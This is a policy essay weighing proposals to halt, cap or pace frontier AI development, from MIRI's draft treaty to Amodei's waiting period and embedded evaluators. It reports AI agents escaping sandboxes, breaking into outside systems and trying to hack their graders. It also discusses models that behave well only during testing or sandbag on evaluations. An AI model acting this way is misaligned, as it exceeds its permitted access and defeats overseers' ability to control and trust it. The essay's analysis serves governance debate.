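These arguments identify real gaps in the less demanding plans, but the full plan has gaps too. A secret state project or a country outside the agreement could defeat it, and the MIRI draft acknowledges that it is hard to predict how well its safeguards would work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the book by Yudkowsky and Soares argues much more fully that the danger is real than that a treaty is the best remedy or should be enacted now. The MIRI draft supplies part of the missing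 argument, mostly by ruling out alternatives. Completing it would require showing how much of the risk the agreement itself would remove.

### What the agreement would cost

Scher and colleagues list five drawbacks to such an agreement. The world would give up useful AI capabilities. The United States would lose its technological lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information. Industry and financial markets would bear costs. Governments could abuse the powers they gained over chips and researchers.

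They answer the last point by arguing that, on the present course, a private company might build a superintelligence that obeyed it, leaving between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They think a shared system of inspections carries less risk of tyranny than this, and they propose to keep the new powers narrow, transparent and under the control of several states. This reply is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon. It is weaker for those who doubt that it is coming, because they would be accepting the definite harm of surveillance to prevent a dictatorship they consider speculative.

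Some of the burdens would be lighter than they sound. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. A university with a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored building and use it remotely, much as cloud customers do now. People could go on using existing models. A possible model for helping researchers whose work was banned is a centre founded in 1994 that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work.

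The list doesn't estimate any costs in money, and it hardly needs to when every cost is compared with a 10 percent chance of extinction. A government that put the risk at 0.1 percent would want an estimate. In *New Report*, the post that launched the draft, the MIRI Technical Governance Team promised further work on authoritarian abuse, the choice of thresholds and ways countries might get around the rules.

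### Compute caps without a research ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) preceded MIRI's draft. Its fourteen articles would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the limit MIRI later chose, and require developers training systems above 10^21 FLOP to show that they followed safety rules. Miotti now campaigns for prohibition first, but this draft is closer to the opposite approach because it specifies numbers, definitions and a withdrawal procedure.

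Unlike the MIRI plan, Miotti's draft would leave research on algorithms unrestricted. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, which would have to come down as methods improved. This avoids the hardest part of the MIRI plan, policing what scientists may study, but the falling cap would apply to smaller and smaller computers.

Miotti's 2023 treaty would also ban possession and use. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone could download many of them. Applied as written, the treaty would make all of them illegal. The MIRI draft would let people keep using such models and restrict only large modifications.

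Verification is the least developed part of the 2023 text. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate a protocol for independent investigators. They would also negotiate "in good faith" to create an agency that could verify compliance and set the thresholds. The draft provides for settling disputes through consultation and other peaceful means, but it sets no inspection deadlines and lists no penalties. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, even if neither state was the United States or China. That makes it easy to bring into force, but it could be in force without binding any leading developer.

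*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) focuses on hardware. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for cutting off the computing power that a dangerous training run would need, but does not include a draft treaty. It collects eleven mechanisms, mostly from earlier MIRI research, and sorts them into changes to the chips, ways of tracing chips and buyers, and legal controls on production and export.

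Their clearest example is offline licensing. A chip would arrive with permission to perform a fixed number of operations. When it had used them up, it would slow down sharply or stop until the owner obtained a new licence, which could arrive on a physical device. The authority would impose a pause by issuing no more licences. The chips would then stop by default, whereas under the MIRI draft inspectors have to discover a violation and persuade someone to act.

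Al Ramiah and colleagues say a version in firmware, the software built into a chip, might be ready within a year, but a skilled owner could tamper with it. Tamper-proof hardware would need several years of research. A developer might also split one large training run into many small ones, each within its allowance. MIRI's agreement therefore starts with on-site inspectors and treats hardware controls as a later improvement. The button would not stop algorithmic progress either, so its designers suggest that experts revise the threshold regularly. It could be a tool within MIRI's agreement, but it could not replace the articles on research.

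### One permitted project

Other proposals would stop frontier development everywhere except in one jointly run project. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI and a moratorium for everyone else, with a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP. Companies could still build narrow systems, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud. *Taking control* (2023) combined the consortium with a global compute cap so that the laboratory could work without racing anyone.

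The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, then the frontier, and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If that succeeded, it would slowly move to stronger models. If not, it would stop and wait for new ideas. The site would be in neutral territory, perhaps Singapore, and cut off from the internet. Member states would share the benefits, at first mainly scientific discoveries.

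Such a project has two advantages over a complete halt. Researchers could study safety on powerful models, which answers Amodei's point that people learn from the failures of real systems. States would also have a positive reason to join, especially those that could not lead the race alone. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions. They do not want one yet because they do not think any national or international body knows how to align a superintelligence. Ending the race would give the project more time, but its staff would face the same unsolved problem as today's companies.

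Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge some other dangers. The laboratory might discover how to get the same ability from a smaller model, and if that method leaked, others could apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable. Strict secrecy would reduce this risk, but a single closed institution may be slower to find good ideas than many competing groups. As an alternative, Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure. Wide membership would make the moratorium more effective and secrets harder to keep, so they would let many countries join but allow few people into the most sensitive research.

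The project might also grow powerful compared with any one of the states that created it, Finke warns, which is a reason for states not to create it. A company with a dangerous model is subject to a government, but a world monopoly would answer only to its members, who might disagree or come to depend on what it produced. Finke adds that if a treaty could end only after a particular state had joined the project, that state could keep the restrictions in force by refusing to join.

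A multi-sovereign design from 2026 tries to limit this danger by dividing the power to stop the project. An international organisation would control most frontier computing power, but a minority of its members, perhaps 30 percent, could use remote off-switches to shut down chips even if the organisation objected. As a last resort, states with the means could bomb the data centres, which would be located far from cities. These checks would make it harder for anyone to capture the project and use it against the rest. But a bloc of states could threaten a shutdown to win concessions on trade or territory, and no one has yet developed off-switches that a determined government could not disable.

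## The case for slowing development once slowing can be verified

An agreement to halt AI development depends on each side being able to check that the others have stopped. Several leading figures in the AI industry think the means of checking should come first. They want governments and companies to build the tools for a slowdown now and use them together when the need arises. Until then, they do not think one company should stop alone, because its rivals would carry on.

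Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to the players in the prisoner's dilemma. Each would be better off if all of them slowed down, but each gains by racing, whatever the others do. Verification could change this, because a company could then slow down on condition that its rivals did too. This would work only if companies could detect a rival's cheating before it gave that rival a decisive lead.

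### Anthropic's June 2026 report

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out this position in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which is about progress towards full recursive self-improvement, where AI improves itself without human help. They wrote that AI had not reached that point, but that Anthropic was handing more and more of its development work to AI.

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A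 skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models for a better next step. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, improved on the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But in a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. A version of Claude judged the suggestions, which is another reason for caution. Favaro and Clark reply that most progress comes from running many experiments and fixing what breaks, so progress could keep speeding up even if people still had to choose the problems.

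They conclude that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development. If systems existed to verify a slowdown, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what would trigger the pause, what would lift it and who would settle disputes.

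Anthropic's report acknowledges that verifying a slowdown would be hard. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, they use general-purpose inputs, and a developer that cheated could take the lead. The report cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build and "We don't have that long."

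In the sentence about pausing, Anthropic predicts its own behaviour. It does not say how many rivals would have to join, and it would presumably decide for itself whether the verification was good enough. Its firmer promise is to research the systems that a credible pause would need.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a one-sentence statement of 28 July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

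A copy of the list saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later counted more than 1,290, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, also signed, according to Shopifreaks' *More than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, and Meta ask Washington* (2026).

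Like the one-sentence statement of 2023, it could attract people ranging from those who wanted an immediate halt to those who hoped never to need one. The signatures did not bind any company, even one whose chief executive or chief scientist had signed. The day after publication, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported.

### The Hugging Face incident and Amodei's three steps

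A few days before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei gives two reasons for *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay he published on 12 September: this incident and the faster progress that came from using AI to build AI.

Citing an investigation by METR, Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The agents attacked computers that were unrelated to their task and that no one had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei writes that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and he calls the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective". That phrase is an interpretation, but the attacks on unrelated computers are worrying whatever the explanation.

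The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei is more concerned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had been its own.

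He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment research. To gain that time, he proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models.
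2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies, but it could not take the other two steps alone. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to the proposal, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), but their approval did not by itself oblige their companies to do anything.

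### Five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The law would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Internal use matters because a model can speed up research, or attack someone else's computers, before any customer has access to it.

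States could pass stricter laws in most areas. Companies that followed the new law would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, according to passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The speed limit is the most specific of the five. Amodei does not object to companies using AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data, which they have done for years, but he objects to models that build their successors without human intervention or understanding, which he calls "full RSI". To separate the two, in a passage reproduced in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that time, a company could not use a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to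 improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and may extend it. This is separate from the delay to its next model.

An inspector can easily check the length of the wait, but deciding which models the rule covers is harder, since a company might split one large advance into several small ones and argue that none was "significantly" more capable than the last. The inspector would also need records of how the model was used during the wait, and some uses would be hard to classify. For instance, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves its safety but probably also makes it more useful for building the next model.

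The wait may also delay superintelligence only slightly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect was small because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly less capable. Even the 60-day wait would provide only about a third of the shorter period Amodei hopes for.

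These figures depend on the forecasting model, and delay is only part of the wait's purpose. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on its successor. Staff and evaluators could use that time to look for faults. Two weeks might be enough to find an obvious fault, but perhaps not to detect a model that behaves well only during testing.

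### How pacing could be measured

Pacing, the fifth principle, is harder to turn into a rule than a waiting period is. One rule could limit how fast capability grows. METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people. According to Anthropic's report, this length has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. It grows eightfold in a year at the present rate and a little more than threefold at the earlier one. A regulator could in theory require developers to return to the earlier rate.

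METR's scale may be too short for this purpose. Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tests. Developers could also train models to do well on whichever tasks the regulator chose, or to do badly if a low score allowed development to continue. As with tests for superintelligence, the score would come only after training.

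The other approach would be to let development continue only when outside evaluators confirm that safety work has kept up. This is closer to Amodei's own definition of pacing, which includes "adequate time" for safety work. It doesn't need a single scale of capability, but like the guarantee of safety in Aguirre's licensing scheme, it would either amount to a halt or change little, depending on how strictly "adequate" is interpreted.

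In the November essay where he proposes pacing, Amodei also calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June report, which says the company expects it would pause if others verifiably did the same. Better verification could make a pause feasible. It would also weaken the argument about authoritarian states, since China would have to stop too. But it would not affect the argument from AI's benefits, so a government negotiating a pause could not be sure that Anthropic would support one even once verification tools existed.

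### What embedded evaluators have seen

Anthropic began a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting company, on 18 September. Both expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

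In October METR sent a team of six into Anthropic. The team received company equipment and a workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the team's access is similar to an employee's and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators.

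Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove confidential information from what METR publishes. The first results appeared on 5 November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. Much of that material could reasonably be read in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

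METR also studied a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Constantin reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had said it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

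The evaluators had real access and could disagree with the company in public, but an agreement between rivals would require more of them. Anthropic is most reluctant to publish the details that a rival would most want to see, such as how quickly its research is advancing and why. An evaluator can examine those details in private and announce only whether the company has complied, but then the rivals have to trust the evaluator. American companies might accept METR in that role, but the Chinese government would have less reason to trust an American non-profit that its own officials could not check.

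*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR could not do the job even for one company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also thought METR had too few people. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors act for a regulator, while METR's only authority over Anthropic is what the company grants. Anthropic can withdraw that authority, although the headline of Nolan (2026) is *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

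METR's November findings rebut part of this criticism, since an evaluator beholden to Anthropic would hardly have suggested that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. But METR still has no power to stop a training run. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators, as Amodei proposes, would at least prevent a company from sending evaluators away when their findings became inconvenient.

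### Commitments and requests

None of the documents creates a legal duty to slow down. The table applies the six-part test and separates the steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily from what its leaders and the July signatories ask of others.

| Item | Anthropic's own commitments | Requests to governments and other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To give safety work time to keep up with capability | The same, across the industry |
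| Prohibited acts | Using a new frontier model for capabilities research straight after training | The same for every frontier company |
| Measurable limit | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first; pacing still needs a measure |
| Verification | Evaluators inside the company | Evaluators inside every frontier company, and international tools that have yet to be built |
| Response to a violation | Public reports by evaluators | Liability for harm, with any further penalties for Congress to set |
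| Conditions for ending | Anthropic may change the waiting period | An agency could lengthen the waiting period; the terms of a joint pause are open |

The left-hand column is more concrete than most calls for a halt, but it restricts only minor acts. The right-hand column would slow development much more, and almost all of it depends on people outside Anthropic.

### Objections from critics

Critics first object that Amodei has a financial interest in a coordinated slowdown. Karpf accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Amodei set the pace when his company is winning the race. In September the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would keep its lead. Amodei himself argues in favor of coordinated pacing that companies would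 not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage".

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. He argues that when Anthropic adopts a good practice, rivals copy it because they compete for the same staff, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Constantin reports that more than 100 of Anthropic's technical staff, including several senior leaders of capabilities research, are moving to safety and security work, which is some recent evidence that the company will make sacrifices. But Anthropic's waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everybody, and BNN Bloomberg attributes the difference to pressure from investors to release models quickly. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limits, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

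A second objection is that the condition for slowing down may never be met. Each company can wait for the others, and each government can point to a rival it does not trust. New developers may reach the frontier during the negotiations. Anthropic's June report acknowledges most of these difficulties, but it sets no date after which the company would slow down even without verification. If verification tools take ten years and dangerous systems take two, a pause that waits for the tools would come too late to protect anyone. Supporters of verification can answer that the tools therefore need urgent funding, which is what the July signatories asked for.

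The third objection is that companies need nobody's permission to slow down. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, uses an image similar to Scher's, of a car in fog near a precipice, and objects that Amodei plans to slow down when he should stop. Even if there are six more generations of models before people lose control, which Häggström considers optimistic, waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days. He supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do.

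Anthropic had already conceded in its June report that one laboratory could pause immediately, but argued that this would only change who was in front, without starting the wider public discussion that is missing. It also warned that a slowdown that let the least careful developers catch up might leave everyone less safe. Amodei adds that a company has more influence over the others while it leads, though he admits that the "Race to the Top" still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz responds that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has less reason to race for first.

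This disagreement is mostly about how governments and the public would react if one company paused alone. Little of it is about the time gained, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's own account, and a rival would soon replace whichever one stopped. Supporters of SURA expect people to take notice if a leading company gave up its position and explained that the work was too dangerous to continue. Anthropic expected a lone pause to do little for public debate, and no leading company has yet tried one.

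## The case against a halt

Some people oppose a halt because they doubt that superintelligence is coming. Others take the danger seriously but think a halt would sacrifice too much, would fail, or would make things worse. Stronger evidence of danger might persuade the doubters, but it would not answer the other objections.

### Lives lost to delay

The benefit people cite most often is medicine. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a halt would lead to deaths that the new medicine would have prevented.

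In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide audience, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive today will otherwise die of something. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that went well would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance of catastrophe is p, building it gives each person an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below about 97 percent.

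This calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Most advocates of a halt want to wait until it is safe, so a fairer comparison sets the deaths during the wait against the risk that waiting removes. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Removing the entire 10 percent risk on which Scher and colleagues base their case would then justify a halt of about 14 years, but not one of several decades. Removing the near-certain risk that Yudkowsky and Soares believe in would justify a halt of more than a century.

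Advocates of a halt can reply that Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent every later generation, and anyone who gives those lives much weight will accept a far longer delay. The assumption of instant cures is optimistic, because even an excellent drug design has to be tested and manufactured. A halt like MIRI's would also preserve some of the benefits, because it would still allow specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and whose developers at Google DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

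The military benefit is different because it depends on having better AI than a rival. In *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026), Riley quotes Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". Asked about a coordinated slowdown, Clayton replied, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy." A halt that both sides kept would leave them in roughly the same relative position, so his argument is weaker against a verified halt than against stopping alone or trusting a rival who cheats. Even under a verified halt, though, the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead.

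### Whether someone would continue anyway

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reject a voluntary moratorium in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a moratorium. Without verification, each state would suspect the others of working in secret, so it would continue its own work. Only the most scrupulous developers would then stop, leaving the others to develop superintelligence.

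Scher and colleagues agree that an unverified promise would fail, which is why their draft includes inspectors and penalties. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a government that cheats gains only if it can control what it builds. If superintelligence built with present methods would kill its makers too, a government that understood this would have no reason to build one in secret. Game theorists would call this an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each player prefers to cooperate if the others do.

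But this reply works only if leaders share the belief. A president who put the risk of losing control at 5 percent might accept it in exchange for lasting military supremacy, and one such president would be enough to undermine the agreement.

The objection is also partly self-fulfilling when it comes from a government that could help make a halt possible. In early October 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A Chinese official could cite that refusal to argue that the Americans would never stop.

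### Surveillance and central control

To enforce a halt, governments would need to know where the chips are and what they are computing, and perhaps also what researchers are working on. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, described a world government that controlled all computers and logged every keystroke to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI. He wondered whether this would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, expressed a related worry that AI would not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

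Under MIRI's draft, China would share control of the body that classifies research, so an authoritarian government that voters could not remove would have a say in what scientists in democracies may study. A government could also use its new powers against people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. For example, it could classify a dissident's encryption software as a way of hiding training runs.

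Scher and colleagues answer that an uncontrolled race could concentrate power even more. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how that might happen. Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed soldiers and officials, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did those jobs would remove this check. A head of state could have systems built that obeyed only him, or a company's staff could build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later bought. A small group might also keep the strongest models to itself.

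This is a serious answer to people who prefer the present race because it seems freer, but it does not show that a halt is the only remedy. Davidson and his co-authors recommend more limited measures that a government could adopt while development continued, such as wider access to advanced capabilities and audits of AI systems for hidden loyalties.

The amount of surveillance a halt needs depends mostly on the size of the computers it covers. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres would hardly affect anyone outside them. If better algorithms made dangerous training possible on home computers, a government would have to choose between the surveillance Thiel fears and a rule it could not enforce. Advocates of a halt cannot promise that this choice will never arise, but they can offer to have the surveillance powers expire on a fixed date unless legislatures renew them, though legislatures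 often renew such powers.

### Learning by building

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the AI research group EleutherAI, argued that alignment research depends on feedback. Researchers train a system, find out how it misbehaves and correct their methods. If a pause confined them to weaker models, they would lose feedback on stronger ones and might spend years on theories that turned out not to apply. Engineers made aircraft and bridges safer in much the same way, by building them and investigating what failed.

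This method works only if people survive the failure and act on what they learn from it. The first condition does not hold for a superintelligence that could stop its makers from correcting it. The record on the second was mixed in 2026. OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These cases also support Belrose's argument, because they gave researchers real misbehaviour to study.

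Researchers could continue this kind of research on existing models during a halt, but its value would depend on whether the findings applied to stronger models. If the most dangerous traits appear only above some level of capability, a halt below that level would leave researchers without examples of the problem they most need to solve. A later halt would provide those examples, but only after developers had built models with the dangerous traits.

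### Letting AI do the safety research

Some opponents of a halt hope to avoid this problem by having AI do the research. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The team would first develop a training method that still worked on tasks people found hard to judge, partly by using other AI systems to help evaluate the answers. Next, the team would search the model's behaviour and internal workings for problems. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. Once the automated researcher passed, OpenAI could run many copies of it and use their results to align the next, stronger system.

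Leike's main argument is that checking research is usually easier than doing it. A few people could therefore supervise a great deal of automated work, and safety research could speed up along with everything else. Halting too early would give up this opportunity.

OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. The dissolution is better evidence of the company's priorities than of a flaw in the idea, which other developers have taken up.

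This approach is technically difficult because some alignment claims are much harder to check than others. A person can check whether a method makes a model lie less often by rerunning the experiment. But the decisive test of whether a system will stay obedient once nobody can switch it off would come too late to help. An automated researcher with goals of its own might also produce convincing work with a deliberate flaw. MIRI's draft calls the approach a gamble for such reasons. Supporters can reply that it is also a gamble to wait for human researchers to solve the problem with no deadline and no strong models to study.

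### Objections to any halt, and objections to a bad one

Even under a fair and well-verified halt, some people will die before delayed treatments arrive. If weaker models turn out to teach researchers little about stronger ones, a halt would also prevent researchers from learning about the stronger ones by building them. A better design would not remove either loss, so an advocate has to argue that avoiding extinction justifies both.

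The force of other objections depends on the terms of the halt. Bostrom's 97 percent figure compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it applies to the permanent ban in the Sanders bill but much less to a halt with conditions for ending. Clayton's point about coming first is strongest against a halt by one country. In many of Bostrom's models, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

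Another objection of this sort in Belrose's paper concerns what researchers call hardware overhang. If a halt stops training but lets factories keep making chips, developers will have a large unused stock when the halt ends. If the stock doubled every year, they would have 32 times as much computing power after five years. Capability might then jump within months, giving people less time to notice and correct faults than if development had never stopped. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 did not address this problem, although the build-up would have been small. Under MIRI's controls on chips and training, the stock would be smaller and developers could not use it freely.

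Objections about surveillance and infeasibility can apply to any halt or only to present plans. Someone who thinks that no government should ever have the surveillance powers a halt requires, or that no inspector could ever find a hidden project, objects to any halt. Most critics claim only that present plans give governments too much power or could not catch a state determined to cheat.

### The American government's alternative

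The US government's approach combines national leadership with self-regulation by companies. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Kratsios called for firmly rejecting attempts at global governance of AI and offered other countries American technology instead. The White House announced that, under the American AI Exports Program, partner countries could run American systems while keeping sensitive data at home, include their own leading AI companies in the export package, and apply for new forms of finance. The programme gives countries a reason to align themselves with Washington, but it cannot stop anyone from building superintelligence.

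The domestic part followed on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so the accord concerns AI in general, not just superintelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

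According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
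3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", as Basu reports.

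David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the President's council of science advisers, had made the case for this approach two weeks earlier. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply to the companies that wanted coordinated pacing. Sacks wrote that they are the frontier, so the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for them to agree not to build it. He told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. After the signing, he said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

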